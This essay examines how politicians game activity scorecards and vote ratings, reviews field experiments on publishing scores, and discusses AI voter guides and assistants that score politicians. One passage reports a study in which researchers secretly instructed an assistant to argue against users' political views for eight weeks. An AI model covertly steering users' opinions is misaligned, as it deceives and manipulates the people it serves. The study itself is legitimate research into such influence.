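TheyWorkForYou, a British website run by the charity mySociety, used to rank members of Parliament by how active they were. In a debate recorded in Parliament's official report, Hansard (2006), the Conservative MP Peter Luff called the site "chief among the villains" behind the large number of written questions to ministers. Luff said some MPs tabled long lists of questions to look active and let researchers submit them on forms the MPs had signed in advance. The site ranked David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, 323rd of 644 MPs for written questions, 119th for using three-word alliterative phrases and 628th for attending votes.

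Luff had some evidence that MPs didn't care much about many of the questions. Parliamentary clerks estimated that MPs followed up on only about 30% of the questions that clerks had found a problem with and asked to discuss. On one day in June 2005, four MPs accounted for 47% of the ordinary written questions.

mySociety's *Launching TheyWorkForYou Votes* confirms that the rankings changed behaviour. MPs began speaking very briefly in debates to move up the table, so the site removed the rankings. It now compares MPs only with others in their party. Ben Worthy, an academic at Birkbeck who led a two-year study of such sites, told mySociety's audience that he had found very little recent gaming and that most of it dated from the time of the rankings. The study also found better conduct. MPs now spend more time explaining their votes, and when one gets into trouble over undeclared interests,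 others hurry to declare theirs.

The rankings probably explain less of the increase in questions than Luff suggested. The daily average rose from 302 in 2000–01 to 460 in 2001–02, before TheyWorkForYou existed. It rose again, from 456 to 596, in 2005–06, when the rankings were online, but MPs were also making more use of electronic submission.

Written questions have since surged without those rankings. Sky News' *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year* reported 90,331 questions to key departments in 2025, up from 49,125 in 2024, and AI has been blamed for the rise. According to the Procedure Committee's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026), 30 MPs submitted 38% of all questions in 2025, and one submitted 2,866. When a chatbot can draft a question in seconds, the number of questions an MP submits is a poor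 measure of how hard they work.

In *A Multidimensional Ranking of Members of Parliament*, Tofallis, Dunk and Spencer (2022) still ranked MPs by counts of speeches, votes attended and written questions, and made no apology for any effect on MPs' future behaviour. Their measure of speeches ignores length and quality, so MPs could again raise their scores with very brief contributions.

### Activity counts in the European Parliament

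VoteWatch, a website that tracks members of the European Parliament, launched in May 2009. *Effects of Transparency on Behaviour in the European Parliament* (Hix, Hagemann and Frantescu, 2012) followed 308 members who sat both before and after the launch. These members asked more questions, proposed more motions and made more speeches in the two years after the launch than in the same part of the previous term. But a new treaty gave the Parliament more power in December 2009, which could also explain the increase.

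To separate the two, Hix and colleagues picked 184 of the 735 MEPs at random and e-mailed them their own VoteWatch figures monthly for six months. Overall, these MEPs' behaviour did not change significantly more than the others'. The researchers, one of whom worked for VoteWatch, suspect that the other MEPs already knew about the site, which is plausible but leaves the site's effect unproven.

Effects did appear in some countries and parties. For example, Swedish MEPs who got the e-mails asked more questions than other Swedish MEPs. But 27 countries, six kinds of behaviour and two comparison periods give up to 324 results, and about 16 of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

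Members produce more of what is easy to produce. Figures in the European Parliament's *Explanations of Vote* (2022) add up to almost 60,000 written explanations in 2015, against about 1,050 spoken ones. An MEP can file a written explanation without waiting for a turn to speak. The figures don't show why members filed so many, and the explanations may be useful to voters.

A parliament can limit how many questions and motions its members submit. A proposed reform of the European Parliament would have allowed each member at most 20 written questions in three months and one motion a month. The rules that took effect in January 2017 did limit both, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Overhaul of EU Parliament rules met with mixed reaction*, although the stated aim was efficiency. Luff had argued against such caps in Britain because MPs sometimes have good reason to ask many questions, as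 he had during an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. He preferred making MPs hand in their questions in person, which would make padding more tiresome without stopping anyone who wanted an answer.

### Ways to look good on a roll call

Votes are harder to inflate than questions, but politicians can still look more faithful than they are, for example by voting for a bill that cannot become law. In December 2015 the U.S. Senate voted to repeal much of Obamacare, knowing that President Obama would veto the bill. When a similar repeal came up in July 2017, with a Republican president ready to sign it, six Republican senators who had voted yes in 2015 voted no. A scorecard for 2015 would have shown all six as reliable supporters of repeal.

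Opponents can also write symbolic motions to damage a politician's score. In Britain, opposition parties choose the subject of debate on certain days and can word a motion so that voting against it looks heartless, even if passing it would change nothing. mySociety no longer includes these votes in its summaries, which concentrate on votes with an effect in Parliament. Leaving them out also removes some evidence about opposition MPs, who rarely get to vote on their own proposals otherwise.

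A legislator who is willing to help pass a bill can also wait until it has enough votes, then vote against it. The political scientists David King and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2003 that leaders in Congress get reluctant members to promise their votes if needed. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and has 48 firm supporters and six reluctant ones. The leader needs only three of the six and lets the others vote no to please their voters. All six were willing to pass the bill, but a scorecard will show three for it and three against. Software could look for legislators who do this often, since they may tend to vote yes on close bills and no on bills that pass easily.

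A simpler way to raise a score is to miss votes that would lower it. In 2018 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, was abroad when MPs voted on a third runway at Heathrow, which he had long opposed and his government supported. Suppose a legislator would side with voters in nine votes and against them in three. Attending all 12 gives a score of 75. Missing those three raises the score to 100 if the publisher ignores absences, but leaves it at 75 if absences count as wrong votes.

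A group of environmental organisations that scores MEPs gives 0 for a missed vote, according to CAN Europe's *Response to Concerns over EU Parliament Scoreboard Methodology Regarding MEP Absences*. This removes the incentive to skip a vote to avoid a bad score, but it also punishes people who are ill or caring for relatives. In 2013 The Sun withdrew a story about "lazy MPs" after it emerged that some of them had significant caring responsibilities. Excusing absences for stated reasons, as the League of Conservation Voters does, is fairer, provided the publisher checks the reasons.

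Party leaders can sometimes keep a vote off the record. When Hix and colleagues wrote, the European Parliament recorded how each member voted in only about a third of its votes. Final votes on legislation had to be recorded, but most others were recorded only if a political group or 5% of members asked in advance. A group's leaders could ask for a recorded vote to put their opponents on record, or not ask to spare their own members. In Britain, the Commons set the target of net zero emissions without a recorded vote. mySociety includes a few such decisions in its summaries, but warns that when nobody calls for a vote, either everyone may agree or the losing side may have seen no point in spending the time.

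Politicians can also protect their scores by making vague promises. A candidate who makes ten specific promises and keeps seven scores 70%. A rival who makes nine vague promises and one easy one can score 100% by keeping the easy one, because nobody can check the others. For example, no roll call could prove that someone had broken the Builders Pledge to govern by the will of all their constituents. A publisher should therefore print the number of promises it could not score next to the percentage.

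### Voting with the Freedom Index in mind

Idaho's legislators can see how a vote will affect their score before they cast it, because the Idaho Freedom Foundation publishes its ratings of bills in advance. Several lawmakers told KTVB, a Boise television station, that they had seen many colleagues look up the ratings on the House floor before voting. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, said some knew nothing about a bill except its rating. Another Republican, Clark Kaufman, said he could recognise a badly rated bill by the amount of red on the voting board.

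Mary Souza, a former Republican state senator, wrote in the Coeur d'Alene Press (*All the bills?*) that any negative score, even a mild one, brings "no" votes from the foundation's loyalists. Her example was a bill to give hazard pay to firefighters working on active wildfires, which the foundation rated −1.

These accounts come mostly from critics describing other people's motives. A member who shares the foundation's views would vote the same way without a rating, and legislators also check what other lobby groups think. Stronger evidence would come from bills whose rating changed between two votes while the text stayed the same. If members switched sides when the rating changed, shared beliefs would be an unlikely explanation.

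Senator Melissa Wintrow, a Democrat, described changing a bill to improve its rating. In 2021 she proposed removing an exception for married couples from Idaho's rape law. The foundation rated the bill poorly, partly because adults who had married minors could have faced statutory rape charges. Wintrow thought the bill would fail with that rating, so she added language that kept the protection for those adults. The rating became neutral and the bill passed. The foundation's rating had therefore changed the law itself, regardless of what Wintrow's own voters thought of its objection.

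Brian Almon, who used to work for the foundation, defends the practice in the Gem State Chronicle. He writes that the foundation's staff tell legislators where it stands on a bill and that a vote will affect their score, and that this is "simply advocacy", no different from other lobbying. Idaho's main business lobby also rates bills before the vote. Wayne Hoffman, then the foundation's president, defended rating bills even before committee hearings, arguing that nobody needs to hear a debate to know that a bill expands government.

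Almon is right that a group may tell legislators what it wants and publish how they respond. But the more members follow the ratings, the less the index independently measures their beliefs. A score of 95 might belong to a convinced conservative or to someone who checks the rating before every vote. Following the ratings also makes Oren's statistical comparison harder to interpret, since the Freedom Index may match Idaho's voting patterns partly because some legislators vote the way it recommends.

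Almon himself advises members not to chase high scores. He says voters may have to choose between a legislator who scores 95% but does little else and one who scores 75% but writes good bills and gets them passed. This is an example of Holmström and Milgrom's problem. He also sees some truth in the conservative writer Will Chamberlain's complaint that report cards "actively incentivize losing", because they penalise members who vote for the least bad bill that can pass.

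An AI scorer could make this kind of adjustment much easier. Wintrow had to satisfy human analysts, but if a publisher names its model and prints its rubric, a legislator's staff can run drafts through the same model until one scores well. That would be useful if the draft moved closer to what voters want, but the staff could also look for the smallest change that raises the score.

### Strategic answers to questionnaires

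Candidates who fill in a voting advice application have even more freedom, because they choose their own answers and those answers aren't legally binding. If 60% of voters favour a wealth tax, a candidate who privately opposes it can answer "agree" to match most users more closely.

The matching formula can also encourage hedging. Suppose half the voters answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5. A candidate who answers 3 is two points from every voter, while one who answers 1 matches half the voters and is four points from the rest. Both have an average gap of 2. But if the application squares the gaps before averaging them, the first candidate's average is 4 and the second's is 8, so the candidate who avoids taking a side looks closer to the electorate.

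Designers can ask for evidence of the positions politicians claim to hold. The EU Profiler, an application for the 2009 European elections, let parties place themselves but also had researchers place them using manifestos and other documents, then compared the two placements. This works less well for individual candidates, who may have written very little.

Daniel Schwarz, Lisa Schädel and Andreas Ladner (2010) compared successful candidates' answers on smartvote, the main Swiss voting advice application, with their later votes in parliament on matching subjects. The answers and votes agreed about 85% of the time. The answers are therefore useful for predicting votes, but this agreement doesn't prove that candidates gave them sincerely. Someone who gave a popular answer for tactical reasons and then felt bound by it would also count as consistent, and voters might be content with that. The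 comparison also leaves out losing candidates and every question that never came to a vote.

### Publishing the rubric or keeping it secret

If a publisher reveals exactly how it scores politicians, anyone can check the results, but politicians can also find the easiest way to gain points. A secret rubric is harder to exploit, but people have much less reason to trust it. In a debate recorded by the European Parliament (2019), the Portuguese MEP Nuno Melo attacked MEP Ranking, a website that rated members' work, as "a shame for democracy". He asked who owned, supervised and developed the algorithms for such rankings. Politicians with bad scores have an obvious reason to complain, but voters need answers to the same questions.

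Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In a 2016 model by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, a publisher chooses and announces a rule, expecting people to change whatever it measures if they would gain more than they lose by doing so.

Suppose a group wants to endorse legislators whose honest score is at least 70. Legislators can raise their scores with symbolic votes, each point takes one unit of effort, and an endorsement is worth 15 units of effort to them. If the cutoff is 70, everyone with an honest score of at least 55 will reach it. If the group raises the cutoff to 85, only legislators with an honest score of at least 70 will reach it, so the group endorses the right people. But a legislator with an honest score of 70 now has to spend 15 units of effort on symbolic votes to get an endorsement they already deserved. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that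 this burden can fall most heavily on those who find it hardest to change their results, which in a legislature might mean members with few staff.

A publisher does better to score things that a politician can improve only by doing what voters want. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2019) studied rules that never lower a score for a better result. They proved that if any such rule can bring about a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. A publisher therefore gains little from an elaborate formula. It should choose carefully what to count and give little or no weight to bills that cannot pass.

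Keeping the scoring rule secret can backfire even as a defence against gaming. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues showed in 2021 that when people have to guess a hidden rule from other people's results, their wrong guesses can make the classification less accurate than it would be under an open rule. Some legislators would also guess better than others, because those with friends at the organisation could find out how the scoring works, while new members or opponents could not.

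### Compromises

A publisher can disclose its scoring method without revealing in advance which votes will count. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) found that people divide their effort more evenly between tasks when they don't know how much each will count, though this also exposes them to more risk. The publisher could fix the rubric before the session and draw the scored votes by public lottery afterwards.

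Suppose a score counts only 40 of the 400 votes in a session. If legislators know which 40 in advance, changing one of those votes moves their score by 2.5 points, and changing any other vote has no effect. If a lottery picks the 40 after the votes are cast, each vote has a 10% chance of moving the score by 2.5 points, or 0.25 points on average, so legislators have no short list of votes to target. But for a legislator who agrees with voters 70% of the time, a score based on 40 randomly chosen votes has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

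With a language model, the publisher can count all 400 votes instead. Each vote is then worth 0.25 points, which gives politicians the same incentive without the luck. A lottery is still useful for choosing which of the model's ratings people should check, because nobody can predict which bills the checkers will read.

| Method | Can the publisher pick votes to suit a result? | Can politicians target the scored votes? |
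|---|---|---|
| Choose and rate bills before the vote | Only by predicting who will vote which way | Yes |
| Fix the rubric, choose votes afterwards | Yes | Only by guessing |
| Fix the rubric, draw votes by public lottery | No | No |
| Fix the rubric, count every vote | No | No |

Fixing the rubric in advance is not enough if the publisher can still pick the votes by hand, as groups that favour close votes do. However the votes are chosen, legislators can still add symbolic votes to the record, so the rubric should exclude votes that could not change anything.

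A publisher can keep part of the rubric secret during the session and still prove afterwards that nobody altered it. Before the session, the publisher posts a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone edited a single word. After the session, it releases the document so that anyone can compute the code again and compare. Legislators may object to being judged by rules they couldn't read, although the objection is weaker if the rules only apply a platform they ran on. The secrecy lasts only one session unless the publisher writes a different rubric for the next one, and then scores from the two sessions are not comparable.

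## What field experiments show about publishing scores

Politicians have a reason to game a score only if it can affect their careers. Researchers have tested whether scores can do so in field experiments, giving the information to randomly chosen politicians or voters and comparing them with the rest. Most of these experiments predate AI scoring, and most of the scorecards measured how hard politicians worked, not how closely they followed voters' wishes.

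### Effects on politicians

In *Policing Politicians*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2012) tested a scorecard for Uganda's parliament. A local organisation, the Africa Leadership Institute, graded all 319 elected members each year on their work in debates, in committees and in their constituencies. In December 2007 the institute announced that it had picked 147 members at random and would hold public workshops about their scores before the 2011 election. Those members had time and good reason to improve, but the researchers found no sign that they did, and the workshops had no detectable effect on who won re-election.

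Only one in eight voters claimed to have heard of the scorecard, according to Humphreys and Weinstein. People in areas with workshops were more likely to know about it, but their beliefs about how well their member served the constituency matched the published grades less closely than other people's did. Politicians may have used the workshops to present their grades as better than they were. Some members tried to prevent the workshops by telling local officials not to cooperate or by sending the police.

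In a pilot analysis cited in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012), members chosen for publicity were 50% more likely than others to take part in later sessions. This difference did not hold in the full study.

A scorecard for Ugandan district councils had better results, though only in some places. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2018) followed 408 politicians in 20 districts. ACODE, a Ugandan civil society group, gave each one a yearly score out of 100 for duties such as attending council sessions, meeting constituents and inspecting schools and clinics. All the politicians received their scores. For a random half, ACODE also presented the scores to constituents at community meetings in 2013 and 2014 and sent out text messages. The experiment therefore measured the effect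 of telling voters about the scores, not of scoring itself.

Across all constituencies, telling voters the scores improved a combined measure of performance by 0.04 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. In competitive constituencies, where the winner's margin in 2011 was below the median of 22 points, the improvement was 0.17 standard deviations. That equals about three points out of 100 on ACODE's own scorecard.

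Those politicians did more than pad their scores. Their colleagues also rated them more highly, and they helped an average of 2.1 schools apply for a small grant, compared with 1.37 for politicians in the comparison group, even though the scorecard gave no credit for this. Health and school services did not measurably improve. The result for competitive seats needs some caution because competition was not randomly assigned and the gap between competitive and safe seats was only just statistically significant.

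In Vietnam, a one-party state, publicity may have done harm. Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, an online newspaper, to publish profiles of 144 of the National Assembly's 463 delegates, chosen at random. The profiles included scorecards and transcripts of the delegates' questions to ministers. On average, the profiles didn't change how delegates behaved. But where internet subscriptions were most common, profiled delegates asked fewer questions and criticised ministers over 12% less than the comparison group did. Profiled delegates were also 10% less likely to win re-election, mainly because party leaders declined to renominate them or moved them to harder districts.

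Anderson disputes the negative interpretation in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank comment. The finding about criticism does depend on comparing places with different levels of internet use, which is weaker evidence than the overall comparison. A later experiment in the same country had a more encouraging result. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, Malesky, Todd and Tran gave delegates information about their constituents' opinions, then reminded some of them about the coming election and others about instructions from party leaders. Delegates spoke up more in the assembly after the election reminder, but the reminder about party leaders had almost no effect.

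Two American experiments gave politicians information privately, and both seemed to work. Before the 2012 elections, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler studied 1,169 state legislators in nine states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active. They sent a random third of them letters warning that a bad fact-check could damage their reputation and re-election chances. Just under 3% of the other legislators later received a poor rating or had a claim publicly questioned, compared with about 1% of those who got the warning. The relative drop is big, but it is based on roughly two dozen cases, and some legislators may have said less.

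Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal before the state legislature voted on it in 2008. They gave a random half of the 70 state House members the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote the way their district wanted. This experiment comes closest of all these to testing fidelity to voters, though it covers a single vote and nobody scored the members.

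In a larger experiment, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to view estimates of opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. Legislators may ignore a general database but pay attention to a poll about next week's vote.

### Effects on voters

Voters do respond when shown a scorecard. In 2008, interviewers in the Ugandan parliamentary study showed and explained the scorecard to about a quarter of 4,300 voters. Those who learned that their member was doing better than they had thought viewed the member more favourably, and those who learned the opposite did so less. The typical change was about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. In 2011, the researchers interviewed about half of the original voters again and found no effect on how they said they had voted.

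Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues got a clearer result in Delhi in 2008. Shortly before the state election, they had newspapers delivered to slum households around 200 randomly chosen polling stations. The newspapers contained report cards on the incumbent's activity and spending, and the qualifications of the incumbent and the two main challengers. Turnout rose by about two percentage points, candidates bought fewer votes with cash, and better-performing incumbents won a larger share of the vote.

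More information doesn't always bring more people to the polls. Humphreys and Weinstein cite a Mexican experiment in which news of corruption lowered turnout.

To find out what was typical, researchers planned seven coordinated trials in six countries, in a project called Metaketa I. They agreed on the analysis before seeing any data. The trial in India did not go ahead, so the pooled results, published in 2019, came from Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and two trials in Uganda. In each trial, voters received information about the performance of incumbents or their parties before an election. The researchers separated voters who received good news, meaning performance was better than they had expected, from those who received bad news. In both groups, the pooled effect on support for the incumbent was within about one percentage point of zero and not statistically significant.

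The Brazilian trial shows that surveys can overstate how much audit results affect votes. Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo found in a survey that voters were much less willing to support a hypothetical mayor whose accounts auditors had rejected. But telling voters that auditors had rejected their own mayor's accounts had no noticeable effect on how they voted.

Personalised advice seems to influence people more than a general report card does. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues ran two experiments with voting advice applications during the 2024 British election, one in a survey and one on a real website. The applications gave users a lasting improvement in their knowledge of how close they were to each party on policy, and shifted their party preferences towards the advice.

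That fits earlier research. *The "opinion matching effect" (OME)* cites an analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which linked these applications to higher turnout, changed votes and modest gains in knowledge. People who seek out these applications are often already interested in politics, so studies that don't assign their use at random can overstate their effects.

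### AI voter guides

During the 2024 election, a Stanford team ran an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas to test a chatbot that answered questions using Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* compares people who used the chatbot with people who used their preferred source of election information. The chatbot group reported a stronger intention to vote, less animosity towards the other party, and candidate choices that better matched their policy preferences. They also rated the chatbot as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

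The test is realistic because the comparison group could choose its own sources. But the published summary gives no effect sizes and lists no gain in knowledge, and people who intend to vote may not do so. The better matches might also have come from working through the ballot in an organised way, which a good printed guide could help with too. The team's next trial will examine whether such an assistant gives voters the knowledge they need, using VoteMate, a nonpartisan AI assistant that works from the voter's actual ballot.

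Another experiment from the same election did measure knowledge. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from it. The experiment covered three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties. On questions that required reading further into the guide, the chatbot group was 18% more accurate and took 10% less time to answer. The chatbot did not affect accuracy on basic questions.

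Chatbot users were also about half as likely as the other group to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and 73% more likely to explore more measures when offered them. A week later, though, the two groups did equally well on a quiz without their tools. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted, or which way.

Other experiments point in the same direction:

- The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes research in which conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as people's own internet searches did.
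- *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments with young adults. A chatbot using official party documents improved their knowledge of party positions but had weaker effects on which party they preferred.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* examines what happens when a chatbot goes beyond explaining a ballot and recommends a party. The researchers told Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for in 2025, and for about 12% it recommended one further away.

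These figures overstate how well Gemini matched voters to parties, because the researchers measured closeness on the same three issues they had given it. The voters may have chosen their parties for other reasons, such as competence, pensions or dislike of a leader. Gemini also recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. A standard matching formula, based on experts' ratings of the parties, picked the AfD for 19%, and 15% had voted for it. Most of the extra recommendations went to voters the formula had matched with one of two other parties on the right. None of the voters saw Gemini's advice, so the study can't show whether they would have followed it.

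### Persuasion in everyday use

A chatbot can be very persuasive in a survey experiment and much less so in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion in both settings in the same group of people. They built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After a four-week trial, they secretly instructed the assistant to spend eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other users had an unmodified assistant for those eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

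The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot measure on a $1,500 monthly payment, those shifts would have changed support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chance to use it seldom arose. Four in ten users in that group never saw the subject mentioned. Being in the group made users 51 percentage points more likely to have a persuasive conversation, so the effect on those who had one because they were in the group was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result. Users in the group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, which suggests they noticed something.

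Someone who asks an assistant to rate the candidates has already started a political conversation, so the open version is the closer comparison. But the chatbot in that version argued for one side, so the result is not an estimate of a score's effect.

Such requests are also a tiny share of what people ask. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ask could be much larger than the share of conversations, because a voter may ask about the ballot once and have hundreds of other conversations during a campaign.

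### Why the results differ

Many scorecards had little effect because few voters saw them or learned anything new from them. A simple formula shows how quickly the effect can shrink:

change in vote share = share reached × share who learn something new × share of those who switch

Suppose a scorecard reaches one voter in eight, half of those voters learn something new from it, and a tenth of that half switch to the same candidate as a result. That candidate gains 0.125 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.6 percentage points. An experiment would need roughly 100,000 voters in each group to detect a gain that small reliably. If the scorecard reached every voter, the gain would be 5 points.

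Voters may also switch in opposite directions. A score of 70 is good news to a voter who expected 60 and bad news to one who expected 80. These switches could cancel out and hide an effect in some studies, but they can't explain the Metaketa result, because the researchers analysed good and bad news separately.

How much voters learn from a score depends on what they already know. Before ACODE's meetings in Uganda, constituents' opinions of their councillors were unrelated to the councillors' scores, so the scores contained a lot of new information. An American voter who already knows a candidate's party will learn less from a score that mostly reflects party, as many of Idaho's scorecards do. Voters could learn more from the same score in a primary if it distinguished between candidates of the same party.

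It also matters whether politicians find the scores credible. Many members of Uganda's parliament said the grades did not reflect their work, although the grades for debates correlated at 0.41 with members' ratings of one another. ACODE consulted officials and other local groups about its local government scorecard from the start, and 94% of the politicians it scored wanted the scheme extended to the whole country. The consultation may not fully explain the difference, because the stakes were also lower in local government.

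Politicians can attack an AI's credibility in the same way. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying the model was biased against their party made the conversation less persuasive. A politician with a poor score could therefore weaken its effect on voters by calling the AI biased, whether or not that is true. The publisher could respond by publishing the results of a label-swap test, though some voters will believe the politician anyway.

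Voters can't do much with a score when a seat isn't competitive. A bad score is little threat to a councillor in a safe seat, but it may attract a challenger to one who won narrowly. In Vietnam, party leaders had more influence than voters over who kept a seat, and delegates had reason to avoid embarrassing those leaders. Many American legislators face a serious contest only in the primary, so a score published after it would come too late to put much pressure on them.

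The best time to publish depends on whose behaviour the publisher hopes to change. Politicians need early warning. In 2010, Banerjee and other researchers told a random group of Delhi councillors that a newspaper would report on their performance before the 2012 election, and those in wards with many slums then spent more on the needs of the poor. Voters need a reminder close to the election, because they forget. The Delhi report cards arrived just before people voted, whereas the Ugandans who were shown a scorecard in an interview saw it more than two years before the election.

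### What carries over to AI scores

Nobody seems to have given voters an AI-generated score of a politician's record and then checked how they voted. None of the older trials tested a score that was personalised, conversational or continuously updated. The British experiments on voting advice applications gave users personal matches, but not through conversation, and the matches were with parties' positions instead of individual politicians' votes. The AI experiments tested conversations, mostly about ballot measures, party positions or general election information.

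Assistants could fix the reach problem that weakened the Ugandan parliamentary scorecard. They answer when a voter is already interested, perhaps with the ballot in hand, so it matters less that people forget within a week what they learned. An assistant could also ask what the voter already believes about a politician and begin with the votes that would surprise them. But assistants help only people who ask, and those who follow politics least may never ask, though they may have the most to gain. In the German simulation, following Gemini's advice improved the match 43% more for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

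Scores that AI assistants give voters privately may put less pressure on politicians than a public scorecard. ACODE invited some councillors to the meetings where constituents heard their scores, and texted them whenever it sent score information to voters. Half of these councillors later thought a large share of their constituents knew their score, compared with 37% of the others. A legislator who can't see what assistants tell voters has less reason to respond, unless the same scores are also public.

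Updating a score after every vote might keep pressure on politicians throughout a term. ACODE's scorecard offers some support for this, because the improvement in competitive seats appeared in the first two years of publicity and was no longer detectable in 2014–15, when ACODE released the scores without community meetings. But constant updates might become routine and stop being newsworthy.

The evidence on conduct is harder to apply to fidelity scores. The Ugandan scorecards rewarded effort, such as attending meetings and inspecting schools, which most voters want from their representatives. To raise a fidelity score, legislators would have to change their votes, which may lose them donors or allies or go against their own convictions. The New Mexico experiment suggests that some legislators will follow their constituents' views when they know them, but it did not involve publishing anything.

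A trial could test separately how scores affect legislators and voters. Early in the term, researchers could tell a random group of legislators that an assistant would show their scores to constituents, then compare their later votes with those of other legislators. Before the election, they could give some voters an assistant with the scores and others the same assistant without them, then ask both groups afterward how they voted. Using the same assistant for both groups would isolate the effect of the scores, which neither BallotBot nor the Stanford experiment could do.

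## What changes when millions of assistants score politicians

In 2026 surveys, the share of Americans who use chatbots for politics ranged from 8% to 44%, mainly because pollsters asked different questions. The lowest figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), for which the Pew Research Center asked 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October whether they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of the 8% who said they were, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). So about 3% of adults, or more than 8 million people, had asked for something close to a recommendation.

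The highest figure, 44%, comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults. Asked what best described their reason for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics, 56% chose "I never use chatbots to inform myself about politics", and the other 44% do so at least occasionally. The question was worded as if everyone used chatbots this way and offered reasons such as fact-checking, which probably encouraged some people to pick one. In the same poll, 37% said they would be very or somewhat comfortable using a chatbot to help them "decide which candidate to vote for".

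Caucus AI, the company that tracks what chatbots tell voters, polled 1,892 registered voters from 5 to 10 May, and 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). That is almost double Pew's October figure, but Pew surveyed all adults and asked about current use rather than expected use.

Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. In the same May poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Deliberate use may also grow quickly. Caucus AI points out that the share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 29% in 2004.

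All of this has been observed, but nobody seems to have measured how private scores affect legislators' conduct or election results. Claims about those effects are therefore predictions based on theory or on older technologies such as newspapers.

### One public score or millions of private ones

A published scorecard gives every reader the same score for a politician. An error in it reaches all of them, but the politician, rivals and journalists can see the score and dispute it. Scores that assistants produce privately differ from voter to voter because the standards differ, and usually only the voter sees the result. A legislator can't raise all the private scores at once, since a vote that pleases one constituent will lower the score another sees.

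Suppose every constituent has an assistant that accurately scores the same votes against that constituent's views. A legislator's average score is then the average share of constituents who agreed with each vote, so a legislator gets the highest average by siding with the majority every time. But if each constituent votes for the candidate who scores higher with them, that legislator can still lose. The example below has five voters, three bills, a legislator who voted yes on all three and a challenger who would have voted no on all three.

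| Voter | Views on the three bills | Legislator's score | Challenger's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, no, no | 33 | 67 |
| 2 | No, yes, no | 33 | 67 |
| 3 | No, no, yes | 33 | 67 |
| 4 | Yes, yes, yes | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes, yes, yes | 100 | 0 |
| Average | | 60 | 40 |

Three of the five voters support each bill, so the legislator followed the majority every time. But three of the five see a higher score for the challenger, who opposes the majority on every bill, so the challenger wins.

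The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in 1976. It can't occur if the majorities on the bills average 75% or more. For now it is mostly theoretical because few voters compare candidates bill by bill, but accurate private scores would make it a more practical concern. An assistant could help by showing a district score next to the personal one. In the example, voter 1 would see that the legislator scores 33 with them but 100 with the district.

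### Errors that assistants share

When many people judge something independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out. Assistants' mistakes may not. Suppose N assistants score one politician against the same yardstick. Each assistant's error has a standard deviation of σ points, and the correlation between any two assistants' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error in their average score then has

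variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N]

Adding assistants shrinks the second term in the brackets but does not change the first. The table gives the standard deviation of the error in the average, in points, when σ is 10.

| Number of assistants | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 9.5 |

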